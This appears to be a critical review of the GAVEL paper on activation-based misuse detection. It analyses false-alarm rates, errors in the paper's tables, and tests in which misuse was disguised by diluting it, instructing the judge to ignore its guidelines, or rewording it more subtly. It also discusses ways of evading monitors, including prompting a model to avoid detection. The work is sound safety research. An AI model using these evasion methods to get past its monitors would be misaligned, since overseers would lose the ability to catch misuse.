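In their main experiment, Pankajakshan and colleagues found that GAVEL raised very few false alarms on harmless conversations that resemble misuse. Only OpenAI's moderation tool raised fewer, and it missed most of the misuse. GAVEL did this even though several of its rules, read literally, should flag plenty of harmless conversations. For example, the elections rule covers a civics handout and the phishing rule covers a CV. On ordinary chats with an assistant, GAVEL raised more false alarms than any of the methods they compared it with.

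### The nine-category test

In the main experiment, the researchers monitored Mistral-7B. For each of the nine misuse categories, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations that violate the rule and 500 closely related benign ones, and GPT-5 checked them. The benign conversations for the racism category, for example, ask about the history or culture of particular ethnic groups. In each category, the researchers used 50 of the violating conversations to set thresholds and the other 100 for testing.

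The closely related conversations make this test much harder than most, because a detector that has only learned the topic will flag them. For example, Legilimens, a small network that reads a model's hidden states, flagged almost no ordinary conversations but 70% of the closely related ones. The researchers had trained it on 9,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless conversations, using Llama 2 because Legilimens's design requires that model.

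The table gives each method's averages over the nine categories, followed by its false positive rates on two collections of ordinary conversations.

| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | TPR | FPR, closely related | FPR, UltraChat | FPR, DialogSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| Activation classifier, one label per category | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
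| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RepBending | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Legilimens | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| CAST | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Perspective | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
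| JBShield | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

GAVEL's average FPR of 0.00 on closely related conversations is rounded down from about 0.4%, or roughly 20 false alarms in 4,500 conversations. It flagged about 2% of the harmless conversations in two categories, elections and tax scams, and less than 0.5% in each of the others. Its TPR of 0.94 means it missed about one violation in seventeen, slightly fewer than the rounded averages on the conference slides imply.

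By balanced accuracy, GAVEL clearly leads in three of the nine categories: delusional thinking, elections and romance scams. It ties with OpenAI's tool on racism and anti-LGBTQ content. RepBending beats it on phishing, SQL injection, tax scams and e-commerce scams. The activation classifier and Llama Guard 4 each beat it on two of those four.

GAVEL stands out because it performs well in every category. Its lowest balanced accuracy is 0.92, for tax scams. On elections, RepBending falls to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and the activation classifier falls to 0.75. Based on these numbers, an operator who needs to enforce all nine policies would have good reason to prefer GAVEL, but one who cares only about tax scams would not.

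### How the researchers scored the rivals

Circuit breakers and RepBending retrain a model so that it refuses or breaks down when it handles harmful text. Neither gives a verdict that can be scored, so Pankajakshan and colleagues asked the retrained model to repeat a piece of harmful text. They counted a refusal as a detection and a repetition as a miss, and used a separate language model to judge which had happened.

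This is a reasonable workaround, but it doesn't measure what the two methods are designed to do. A model might copy out a romance scam someone else wrote and still fail to conduct one. So although circuit breakers "caught" only 2% of romance scams and almost no e-commerce scams in this test, a criminal might still be unable to run either scam on a model protected by them.

With only a yes or a no to work from, AUC adds nothing. If ties count as half, it comes to

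$$\text{AUC} = \text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\big] = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1-\text{FPR})}{2}$$

which is just balanced accuracy. The two measures do agree to within 0.01 in every category for circuit breakers and RepBending. They also agree for OpenAI's moderation tool, although that tool produces scores from 0 to 1. The researchers seem to have used only its yes-or-no flags, so an AUC of 0.69 may understate how well its scores rank conversations.

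OpenAI's low average also has a lot to do with which harms the tool covers. It caught no violations in the elections, tax, romance and e-commerce categories. On racism and anti-LGBTQ content, it caught at least 99% and its false alarm rate rounded to zero, making it as precise as GAVEL there. CAST, by contrast, flagged 96% of the harmless e-commerce conversations, even though its AUC for that category was 0.94. Because an AUC that high means CAST usually scored violations above harmless conversations, a stricter threshold would have removed most of those false alarms. Its average FPR of 60% is therefore partly the result of poor calibration.

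The balanced accuracy of 0.93 for Llama Guard 4 looks like a mistake in the paper. On SQL injection, it caught 56% of violations and flagged 3% of harmless conversations, so its balanced accuracy should be about 0.77, but the published figure is 0.89. Plain accuracy on 100 violations and 500 harmless conversations would be

$$\frac{56 + 485}{600} \approx 0.90$$

which is much closer, and the other categories fit the same pattern. The correct average is about 0.88. This error flattered a rival, so fixing it widens GAVEL's lead and moves the activation classifier into second place.

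Perspective's results contain another inconsistency. Its AUC for anti-LGBTQ content is 0.08, but it caught 26% of those violations with almost no false alarms, which alone implies an AUC of at least 0.26. Neither inconsistency affects GAVEL's own scores, but they suggest that the baseline numbers are less reliable than their two decimal places imply.

The input format may also have hurt some competing methods. For every method except GAVEL and the activation classifier, the researchers joined the user's and the assistant's messages into one string, with spaces between them. This makes it hard for a moderation classifier to distinguish a user's question about a scam from an assistant's attempt to run one.

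### The comparison with a trained classifier

The activation classifier is the most important comparison for GAVEL's argument because it reads the same kind of attention outputs and differs mainly in what it detects. On closely related conversations, its average FPR was 7%, compared with GAVEL's 0.4%. More than half of that 7% comes from phishing, where the classifier flagged 35% of harmless conversations. Its FPR averaged 3.5% across the other eight categories and rounded to zero on romance and e-commerce scams.

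Pankajakshan and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on misuse datasets pick up irrelevant patterns. That may well be what happened with phishing. However, they trained the classifier on 9,000 conversations, 1,000 for each category, and all of them were examples of misuse. Without ordinary emails to compare with the phishing conversations, a classifier has little chance of learning what separates them.

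In one sense this is a fair comparison, because the researchers didn't train GAVEL on harmless conversations either, and they count that as one of its advantages. But someone building a probe for real use would include harmless examples, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when they added security questions that resemble attacks. The experiment shows that GAVEL is more precise than a classifier trained without such examples. It leaves open whether GAVEL is more precise than a well-trained one. (Legilimens did have harmless training data and still flagged 70% of the closely related conversations, perhaps because its harmless examples were too different from them.)

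It's also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the rules. GAVEL's detector learned from short texts that Mistral revised while prompted to do so "thinking about" an element, and the classifier learned from whole conversations without that kind of prompt. A classifier trained on short texts about phishing, with the same kind of prompt, would help separate the effect of the rules from that of the training method.

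To illustrate GAVEL's precision, the researchers print a harmless SQL lesson that every baseline flagged and GAVEL didn't. In it, the assistant mentions that a badly formed query might return arbitrary results, which the researchers suggest looked like an attack on a database. GAVEL's rule requires the model to write suspicious SQL itself, so a passing remark doesn't trigger it.

The example illustrates the idea well but is far from typical. Four of the baselines have an FPR that rounds to 0.00 on SQL conversations, so each flagged at most two of the 500. The suggested explanation is also odd for Perspective, which scores toxicity and has no category for database attacks.

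### GPT-4 as a judge

The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the conversations from their text alone. When they gave it the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, it caught 94% of violations on average and flagged 5.7% of the harmless conversations. More than half of those false alarms came from elections.

Without the definitions, GPT-4 caught 92% of violations with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 94% and 1.0% for GAVEL. GAVEL's lead in detection comes entirely from the elections category, where GPT-4 missed a third of violations because it had not been told that the policy covered ordinary political content. Over the other eight categories, GPT-4 caught 95% of violations and GAVEL 94%, and GPT-4 raised about a tenth as many false alarms.

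A text judge released in 2023 was at least as precise as GAVEL on undisguised misuse. Pankajakshan and colleagues also conclude that text analysis is sufficient for overt violations. GAVEL still needs far less computation, and it could be better at recognising disguised misuse. But the claim that it raises fewer false alarms holds only against the moderation classifiers and activation methods in the main comparison, except OpenAI's tool.

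The way the researchers built the test favors a judge that reads only the text. GPT-5 checked the conversations by reading them, so the ones that passed are those a capable language model can classify from the text. This would tend to exclude conversations that can't be classified that way, which are the ones where activations should help most.

### Three figures for e-commerce scams

The paper gives three different false positive rates for GAVEL on harmless e-commerce conversations. Its figures for the racism category are inconsistent in the same way.

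| Test | TPR, e-commerce | FPR, e-commerce | FPR, racism | Average FPR, nine categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main comparison | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Comparison with GPT-4 | 90% | 4% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Comparison of attention outputs with hidden states | 89% | 14% | 9% | 2.7% |

The 0% isn't a misprint, because the balanced accuracy and F1 score beside it also match an FPR of zero. The comparison with GPT-4 is harder to explain. GAVEL's TPR there is the same as in the main comparison for all nine categories, so the researchers presumably used the same detector and thresholds. Yet its FPR is higher in four categories, lower in two and the same in three.

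A smaller sample of the same harmless conversations is unlikely to explain the difference. An FPR that rounds to zero means at most two false alarms among all 500, but a 4% FPR in a sample of 100 would require about four. The paper doesn't give a reason, but the researchers may have used a different set of harmless conversations, or one of the tables may contain errors.

The third test probably involved a separate training run, since its true positive rates differ as well. In that run, GAVEL flagged 14% of harmless e-commerce conversations, about 70 out of 500, but only 1.0% of general benign conversations. The finished system raised almost no false alarms on e-commerce conversations but flagged an average of 4.8% of the general ones. GAVEL's precision therefore seems to depend a good deal on the training run or the thresholds.

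GAVEL raised fewer false alarms than the activation classifier, with an average FPR below the classifier's 7% in all three tests. Its lead over Llama Guard 4 is less certain, because GAVEL's 2.7% is about the same as Llama Guard's 3%, but GAVEL caught far more of the misuse.

### Ordinary conversations

Most conversations on a public service have nothing to do with phishing, taxes or elections. To estimate how often GAVEL would interrupt them, Pankajakshan and colleagues ran it on 1,000 conversations from two public collections, UltraChat and DialogSum. In UltraChat, language models play both the user and the assistant. DialogSum contains everyday conversations between people on subjects such as shopping and appointments.

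GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the UltraChat conversations and 0.8% of the DialogSum ones. If the researchers took 500 from each, that is 44 and 4 false alarms, respectively. They say GAVEL has "minimal false positives" on natural conversations, which is fair for DialogSum but not for UltraChat.

GAVEL flagged 8.8% of UltraChat conversations, more than any of its nine rivals. The activation classifier flagged 3%. With 500 conversations, the 95% confidence interval is 6.6% to 11.6% for GAVEL and about 1.8% to 4.9% for the classifier, so the gap is too wide to be due to chance. One copy of the results table lists 6% and 0% for GAVEL instead of 8.8% and 0.8%. Those figures would narrow the gap, but GAVEL would still be last on UltraChat.

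UltraChat better reflects what an operator would see, because its conversations are between a user and an assistant. Four of the nine rules require the element "create content". This element should rarely appear in DialogSum, where nobody asks an assistant to write anything, but UltraChat's users often ask for an article, an email or a story. When they do, broad rules such as those for phishing and elections would need only one more element to fire.

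It's strange that GAVEL did worse on ordinary conversations than on ones written to resemble misuse. A different scam detector, described in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), did better on ordinary conversations, as one would expect. It flagged 2.7% of generic harmless conversations and 6.6% of harmless ones that resemble the start of a scam, such as a text from a stranger who has the wrong number. The second figure is very rough because it represents only 5 of 76 conversations.

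Part of GAVEL's reversed pattern could come from the way the researchers counted. In a category's own test, perhaps only that category's rule mattered, while on UltraChat any of the nine rules could raise an alarm. If each rule wrongly flagged 1% of conversations, independently of the others, the share with at least one alarm would be

$$1 - 0.99^9 = 8.6\%$$

which is very close to the observed 8.8%. A breakdown of the 44 alarms by rule would show whether this is right or whether one bad rule caused most of them. If one did, an operator could fix it in minutes.

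The thresholds are another possible cause. The researchers set them using conversations written for the experiment, so the thresholds may not suit other text. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the violations in its own benchmark, then ran the detectors on about 1,000 multi-turn chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. One detector flagged 11.6% of these chats, and 20.0% when its threshold was set on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. Two other detectors flagged none with either version. An operator can't tell whether a benchmark threshold will flag too many ordinary chats without testing it on some.

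The lack of ordinary text in GAVEL's training data may also contribute.

### What the rates mean for a busy service

Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is a violation and that GAVEL catches 95% of them. With UltraChat's false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real would be

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.088 \times 0.999} \approx 1.1\%$$

The next table does the same calculation for a million conversations, of which 1,000 are violations, using each of GAVEL's main false positive rates.

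| Source of the FPR | FPR | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closely related conversations, main comparison | 0.4% | about 4,400 | 950 | 18% |
| DialogSum | 0.8% | about 8,000 | 950 | 11% |
| UltraChat | 8.8% | about 88,000 | 950 | 1% |

If the rule's action were to stop the model, a false-alarm rate like the one on UltraChat would cut off one harmless conversation in eleven, which would be unworkable for a public chatbot. The same rate would be tolerable if GAVEL passed its alarms to a text judge. The probe in Anthropic's trial on live traffic sent 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, which isn't much lower. GAVEL might therefore work better as a low-compute first stage than as the high-precision layer its developers describe, though they haven't tested it as a first stage.

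False alarms also build up as an operator adds rules. GAVEL's developers hope that organisations will share large rule sets, as network defenders do. The arithmetic that makes false alarms pile up over a long conversation applies to a large set of rules too. If an operator loads 200 rules, each with an FPR of 0.1% and each independent of the others, the share of harmless conversations that at least one rule flags is

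$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%$$

Real rules share elements, so they would often flag the same conversations, and the total would be lower. But the calculation shows that a rule can perform very well by itself and still raise too many false alarms for use in a large collection. To keep the total at 1%, each of the 200 independent rules would need an FPR of about 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 harmless conversations.

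A test with 500 harmless conversations can't detect a rate that low. If a rule's true FPR is $p$, the chance of seeing no alarms in 500 independent conversations is $(1-p)^{500}$. That chance is still 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{500} = 0.6\%$$

so a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a paper on tampering with conversation histories, uses it to report false positives. By the same rule, showing that an FPR is below 0.005% would take about 60,000 harmless conversations without a single alarm. Nobody could write and check that many by hand for every shared rule, so an operator would have to measure the rate on its own traffic.

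### How far the results carry over

GPT-4.1 wrote both GAVEL's training texts and the test conversations. This could help a detector that has learned to recognize the model's style, as seems to have happened with the small Mistral monitor in the BELLS-O comparison. This advantage is probably smaller for GAVEL, because its training activations come from Mistral's revisions of GPT-4.1's texts. The activation classifier could benefit more, since it was trained on complete conversations written by GPT-4.1, while the moderation tools had no such advantage.

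Mistral didn't write the test conversations either. The researchers must have fed it GPT-4.1's text and read the activations. This isn't a flaw by itself, because a token produces the same activations whether the model wrote it or received it, as long as everything before it is identical. But Mistral might run a clumsier scam or write a blunter phishing email on its own, and the test doesn't show how GAVEL would do on those.

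A more serious doubt is that it's unclear which harmless conversations the researchers used to set the thresholds. They chose the thresholds by weighing TPR against FPR, which requires harmless conversations as well as violations. If some of the harmless ones came from the 500 test conversations in each category, the FPR on closely related conversations would be low partly because the thresholds were fitted to the test. This would also help explain why the FPR is so much higher on UltraChat.

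GAVEL caught misuse in datasets its developers hadn't written. With elements and rules produced by their automated tool, it caught 76% of examples in a phishing dataset, 97% in one on political risk, and 91% and 98% in two sets of hateful statements. The developers report no false positive rates for these tests. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, so the results are little evidence of precision.

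The experiments used small models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Pankajakshan and colleagues noticed that smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations, so GAVEL might be more precise on a larger model. But a larger model also produces longer vectors, which could make GAVEL less precise because it has so few training texts per element.

ICLR accepted the paper, but peer reviewers don't normally rerun experiments. No independent group seems to have published a replication of GAVEL's results. The code and datasets are public, so the easiest useful check would be to run the released detector on UltraChat again and record which rules fire.

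## Does GAVEL still detect misuse that is disguised?

In the GAVEL paper's tests, GAVEL caught 94% or 95% of violations on average under each of three disguises, about the same as without any. GPT-4, judging the same conversations by their text, fell from 94% to between 23% and 84%. However, that gap probably comes more from GPT-4's age and the way GAVEL combines its evidence than from any advantage of reading activations instead of text.

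### Why the two sides expect different results

Advocates of activation monitoring expect a gap like this because a model has to represent a scam internally in order to run one, however innocent the wording. Defenders of text monitoring can reply that activations are themselves computed from text. If $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the model's fixed weights, then

$$h_t = f_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

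so the activations contain nothing that a good enough reader of the same tokens couldn't work out. On this view, a text judge fails only if it is a weaker reader than the model it watches, or if some of the text is missing, such as hidden instructions from whoever set up the chatbot.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this reply in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They gave models anecdotes in which someone asks whether their own behavior was bad, along with a hint about the answer the user wanted. A monitor then had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The monitor was a small trained add-on to the same model. It switched on after the conversation ended and read the model's stored internal state.

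Across four models, monitors that read the state from the original conversation had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. When the model reread the same words in a different chat format, monitors trained on that state scored 0.95 to 0.97. With a paraphrase of the user's message, they scored 0.87 to 0.91. The original activations therefore gave a consistent but tiny advantage of at most 0.014 over the best alternative. Training made a much bigger difference, since asking the model without a trained monitor gave 0.64 to 0.80.

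This supports the defenders' view of where the information is, but not their view of how much computation is needed, because rereading a conversation takes far more than running a probe. It also suggests caution about GAVEL's comparison with GPT-4, because GAVEL's detector was trained and GPT-4 was given only instructions.

### The three disguises

Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted the harmful content with harmless text, added instructions telling the judge to ignore its guidelines, or made the wording subtler. They assume an attacker can remove the harmless text before the victim sees it, so they count an attack as successful if the model produces the harmful content at all.

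Each cell in the table gives GAVEL's TPR followed by GPT-4's, in per cent. GPT-4 had the definitions behind GAVEL's rules.

| Misuse category | Undisguised | Diluted | Instructions to the judge | Subtler wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | 95 / 98 | 97 / 55 | 96 / 55 | 96 / 91 |
| SQL injection | 89 / 99 | 89 / 49 | 89 / 70 | 95 / 95 |
| Delusional thinking | 90 / 90 | 87 / 12 | 87 / 49 | 97 / 56 |
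| Anti-LGBTQ content | 100 / 97 | 100 / 35 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 66 |
| Elections | 99 / 85 | 99 / 15 | 99 / 63 | 100 / 85 |
| Racism | 99 / 97 | 99 / 16 | 99 / 91 | 98 / 87 |
| Tax authority scam | 86 / 96 | 86 / 0 | 86 / 28 | 71 / 91 |
| Romance scam | 100 / 95 | 100 / 24 | 100 / 48 | 97 / 92 |
| E-commerce scam | 90 / 87 | 89 / 1 | 90 / 12 | 100 / 97 |
| Average | 94 / 94 | 94 / 23 | 94 / 56 | 95 / 84 |

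The paper gives no false positive rates for the disguised conditions. This is a serious gap, because disguise can also make a monitor flag harmless text, as happened with GPT-5.2 in the BELLS-O comparison.

### Dilution and instructions to the judge

GAVEL's rules make it resistant to dilution almost by construction, because one token above the threshold is normally enough to establish an element for the whole conversation. If $H$ is the set of harmful tokens and $F$ the added filler, then

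$$\max_{u \in H \cup F} p_{u,c} \;\ge\; \max_{u \in H} p_{u,c}$$

so filler can't cancel a detection. (It could still change the activations of the harmful tokens that come after it, but the results suggest that this rarely mattered.) The drawback is that filler can add false alarms, and the researchers would need to test harmless conversations with the same filler to find out how many.

A text monitor could do the same by judging one message at a time and raising an alarm if any message fails. GPT-4's fall from 96% to 0% on tax scams seems to have happened more because it judged each conversation as a whole than because it failed to understand the scam, which was still in the text. If the prompt asked for the category that best described each conversation, "none" would be a natural answer for one that was mostly about something else. Running GPT-4 on each message separately would show how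 much of the gap comes from judging whole conversations.

The instructions aimed at the judge expose a weakness of judge models, which receive both their policy and the content to check as text. GAVEL's detector can't follow instructions, but neither can an ordinary text classifier that outputs only scores. This result is therefore a reason not to rely on a judge model alone, but it doesn't by itself show that monitoring activations is better than monitoring text.

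### Subtler wording

Of the three tests, the one with subtler wording best shows whether activations reveal something a reader misses, because neither advantage applies. GAVEL still averaged 95% to GPT-4's 84%. Most of its lead came from delusional thinking and anti-LGBTQ content. On phishing, SQL injection, romance scams and e-commerce scams, the two scored within five percentage points of each other.

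GAVEL detected some kinds of misuse more often in the subtle conversations than in the originals. Its TPR rose from 90% to 100% on e-commerce scams and from 90% to 97% on delusional thinking. This may be because rewriting a conversation to seem less suspicious adds warmth and agreement, and GAVEL's rule for delusional thinking checks for both.

On tax scams, GAVEL's TPR fell from 86% to 71%. The rule requires a threat as well as taxation, and a subtler scammer presumably makes milder threats. The conversations were still recognisable as scams, since GPT-4 caught 91% of them with GAVEL's definitions and all of them without. The definitions may have lowered GPT-4's detection rate by directing it to look for an explicit threat. A rule that spells out what counts as a scam is easy to audit, but it misses scams that don't fit the description.

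The paper describes this condition in two ways. In the main text, a language model revises the conversation to be stealthier. In the appendix, the attacker tells the model running the scam that it is being monitored and must avoid detection. The difference matters because the advocates' argument concerns a model that carries out a harmful task. If another model rewrote the conversations and Mistral only processed the result, the test shows that GAVEL can recognise subtle text, but not that a model's activations reveal a scam it is trying to hide.

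None of the three conditions used Base64 or look-alike characters, although GAVEL's conference slides list both as reasons to monitor a model's activations. In the researchers' tests, GAVEL still detected misuse well in Spanish and Mandarin. Encoded text would be a harder test because a model as small as Mistral-7B may decode it poorly. If so, GAVEL would have little to detect, but the model would also be less able to carry out the request.

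### Hidden advertising in medical advice

In another test, the researchers instructed a model to promote a particular medical service while pretending to give unbiased advice. GAVEL applied the healthcare rule described earlier. It caught 182 of 250 such conversations (a TPR of 73%), while GPT-4 caught 61 (24%). On 100 harmless conversations, GAVEL raised one false alarm and GPT-4 raised none.

Someone who reads only the output may not detect this misuse, because honest advice can also recommend a clinic. The model's activations could carry traces of the instruction to promote the clinic. But an operator can usually read that instruction too, and a judge that saw it could easily detect the misuse. The paper doesn't say whether GPT-4 saw the instruction, so its poor result may be due more to not having it than to misreading the text.

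The result also doesn't show that GAVEL detects lying. Because the rule accepts promotion in place of deception, GAVEL could have caught many of these conversations just by recognising sales talk about healthcare. The result would be more impressive if the harmless conversations included openly labelled advertisements and sincere recommendations of specific clinics, but the paper's description doesn't establish that they did. GPT-4's lack of false alarms also suggests that it had a high threshold for flagging conversations, and it might have caught more with a prompt that lowered that threshold.

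### How stronger judges do

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and nobody seems to have published results for a current judge on GAVEL's disguised conversations. Other tests suggest that dilution would reduce a better judge's detection rate much less. Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of it harmless code. The table compares the share of attacks missed in these long prompts with the share missed in short ones.

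| Monitor | Missed, short prompts | Missed, buried in long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging text | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging text | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging text | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Attention probe trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The two stronger judges did no worse on the long prompts, while Flash Lite, the weakest, missed about five times as many attacks. The attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, did even worse. Reading activations therefore protects against dilution only if the monitor also combines its evidence well. These attacks were probably easier to find than GAVEL's, though, because each was a single block of text and many were at the start or end of the prompt.

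In a more recent test, Alfano and colleagues compared Reflection AI's probe with three text judges from 2026. The judges scored long sessions one passage at a time, with the earlier conversation as context. As that context grew longer, both the probes and the judges got worse at picking out harmful passages, but Reflection's probe stayed ahead.

For whole sessions, the result depends on how many false alarms an operator can accept. At the 5% limit described earlier, Kimi K3 was nearly level with the probe. At a 1% limit, the probe caught 80% of harmful sessions, the best judge (GLM-5.3 Flash) caught 73%, and Kimi K3 caught 65%. However, on a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the looser setting, and none of the judges flagged more than 0.09%. The comparison isn't exact because the judges scored those sessions whole.

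An activation classifier can catch more disguised misuse than a weaker judge, even when the judge catches more plain misuse. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with a Llama model acting as judge. The judge caught 86% of plain harmful requests and the classifier 70%. The classifier caught more jailbreaks (71% to 60%) and more malicious instructions hidden in other content (67% to 7%). However, these figures don't come from matched false-alarm rates, and the classifier's lead on jailbreaks disappeared with a stricter threshold.

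*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception by models, offers perhaps the best support for monitoring activations. Its probes came close to the best text monitors at a fraction of the cost, and worked even when a model's deception never appeared in the text. According to the study, though, a probe can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. This limit matters for misuse because a user can lie to the model. If a criminal convinces a model that a phishing email is for staff training, a probe for harmful intent may find none. GAVEL is less vulnerable to this because its elements describe what the model is writing, whatever the model believes about the purpose. For the same reason, it may also flag phishing emails that really are for staff training.

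### Attacks on the elements themselves

GAVEL's tests used general disguises, and the instructions were aimed at the text judge. None targeted GAVEL's elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues call an attack that does so a "CE-level jailbreak" and leave it to future work. They expect it to be difficult, because a tax scammer who stops making threats loses much of what makes the scam work.

That is plausible for some scams, but the result for subtler tax scams is evidence against it. The rewritten conversations still looked like scams to GPT-4, and GAVEL missed 29% of them even though nobody had designed them with its rules in mind. An attacker who could see when GAVEL raised an alarm would presumably evade it more often. Attackers could also learn which elements each rule requires if organisations publish the rules, as GAVEL's developers want them to.

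Research has shown that determined attackers can defeat activation monitors, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do little against attacks that adapt to the defence. Attackers hired by Anthropic found one system hard to break, but it combined an activation probe with a text classifier, so its resistance can't be credited to the probe alone.

Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had already worked on the model they were protecting. Their probe cut the estimated attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, the probe missed at least one successful attack, even though the attacker had designed the attacks without feedback from the probe.

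## Can detectors and rules be shared across models, languages and organisations?

GAVEL's rules and example texts are plain text, so anyone can copy them and use them with any model. The detector learns from one model's activations and works only on that model, so every other model needs its own detector, trained by someone with access to that model's activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues accurately call the rules and example texts "model-agnostic". SC Media used the term for the whole method, which makes it sound as if a company could download GAVEL and attach it to any chatbot.

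### Why a detector doesn't carry over

Two models can represent the same idea with different numbers. In the two-number example from earlier, the first number rose with how threatening a text was and the second with how much it was about tax. The corrected concept vector was (4, 0), with a threshold of 12. Suppose another model stores the same information in the opposite order. The threat at (4, 1) becomes (1, 4) and scores 4, so the old detector would miss it. The accountant's message at (1, 6) becomes (6, 1) and scores 24, so the detector would flag it.

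Nothing in ordinary training pushes two models towards the same arrangement. If $h$ is an activation, $W$ holds the weights that read it in the next layer, and $R$ is a rotation, then (leaving out some rescaling)

$$(W R^{-1})(R h) = W h$$

A model that stores $Rh$, with its later weights adjusted to match, produces exactly the same text as one that stores $h$, but a detector trained on one would fail on the other. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token, so Mistral's detector would run on Llama's activations without an error, but its output would be meaningless.

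Identical copies of a model are an exception, so two organisations that run the same open model could also share the trained detector, a file of 90 to 180 megabytes.

| Part of GAVEL | Another copy of the same model | A different model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Copy | Copy |
| Element definitions and example texts | Copy | Copy |
| Conversations for setting thresholds | Copy | Copy |
| Choice of layers | Copy | Check again |
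| Detector | Copy | Train again |
| Thresholds | Copy, then check on local traffic | Set again |

Retraining takes little computing. The new model has to revise 6,900 short texts. At 30 tokens each and Mistral's speed of 31.8 milliseconds per token, that would take just under two hours on one graphics card, even one text at a time. Setting the thresholds the way the researchers did requires another 910 conversations (20 for each of the 23 elements and 50 for each of the nine misuse categories), which can also be copied. The operator would have to repeat the work, or at least retest the detector, whenever an update changed the model's weights.

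### Who has access to the activations

A company that rents a closed model over the internet normally can't see the model's activations, so it could use GAVEL only if the provider ran the detector. The provider could then let customers load their own rules, since they would need to see only the alerts.

The company could also feed each conversation to an open model that it runs itself, and read that model's activations instead. GAVEL's main experiment worked much like this, because GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and Mistral only processed them. But the company would have to run a 7-billion-parameter model on every conversation, which takes about as much computation as a text classifier of that size and removes GAVEL's main practical advantage. Because the detector would read only the smaller model's activations, it might also miss a disguised request that the rented model can decode but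 Mistral can't.

Rules over text are much easier for such a company to adopt. Besides SYARA, one option is NOVA, which Thomas Roccia of Microsoft Threat Intelligence built to match prompts against YARA-style rules. According to the security newsletter Executive Offense, NOVA logs every match, and a match can stop the request. Anyone who can read the prompts can run NOVA, whichever model answers them.

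Organisations that run open models have all the access GAVEL needs. It could help a bank that hosts an open model as a customer chatbot, but it wouldn't stop a scammer who downloads the same model, because the scammer has no reason to install GAVEL. The research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that probes can make one model harder to misuse, but attackers can still use several. It cites evidence that training an open model on a stronger model's output closes part of the gap between them in harmful capabilities, and that this part grows as the stronger model improves.

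Large laboratories have the activations, engineers and test traffic to use a shared library, but they need one least because they already build probes from their own data. A small company hosting an open model would gain much more from other people's rules, but it may have nobody who can train a detector and set 23 thresholds.

### Tests on other models

Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same example texts and rules on Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, and report that GAVEL worked on all four. This is the best evidence that the texts and rules can be reused across models, since the four models come from different developers. However, the researchers plot only a "weighted accuracy" for each model and category, which combines missed violations with false alarms. It therefore doesn't show whether GAVEL's false positive rate on the other three models was close to its low rate on Mistral.

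They noticed noisier activations in some of the smaller or weaker models, but say that the rules compensated by acting as an ensemble, meaning a group of detectors whose errors partly cancel out. Whether this works depends on the rule. Suppose noise makes the detector miss each element in 10% of the conversations that contain it, independently of the others. A rule that requires two elements then misses

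$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$$

of violations, while a rule that accepts either of two elements, when both are there to find, misses only $0.1^2 = 1\%$. The rules for tax scams and SQL injection each require two elements and offer no alternatives, and on Mistral these two categories had the lowest detection rates, 86% and 89%. (The elections rule has the same form and caught 99%, so the form of a rule isn't the whole explanation.) For false alarms the effect is reversed, with "and" reducing them and "or" adding to them.

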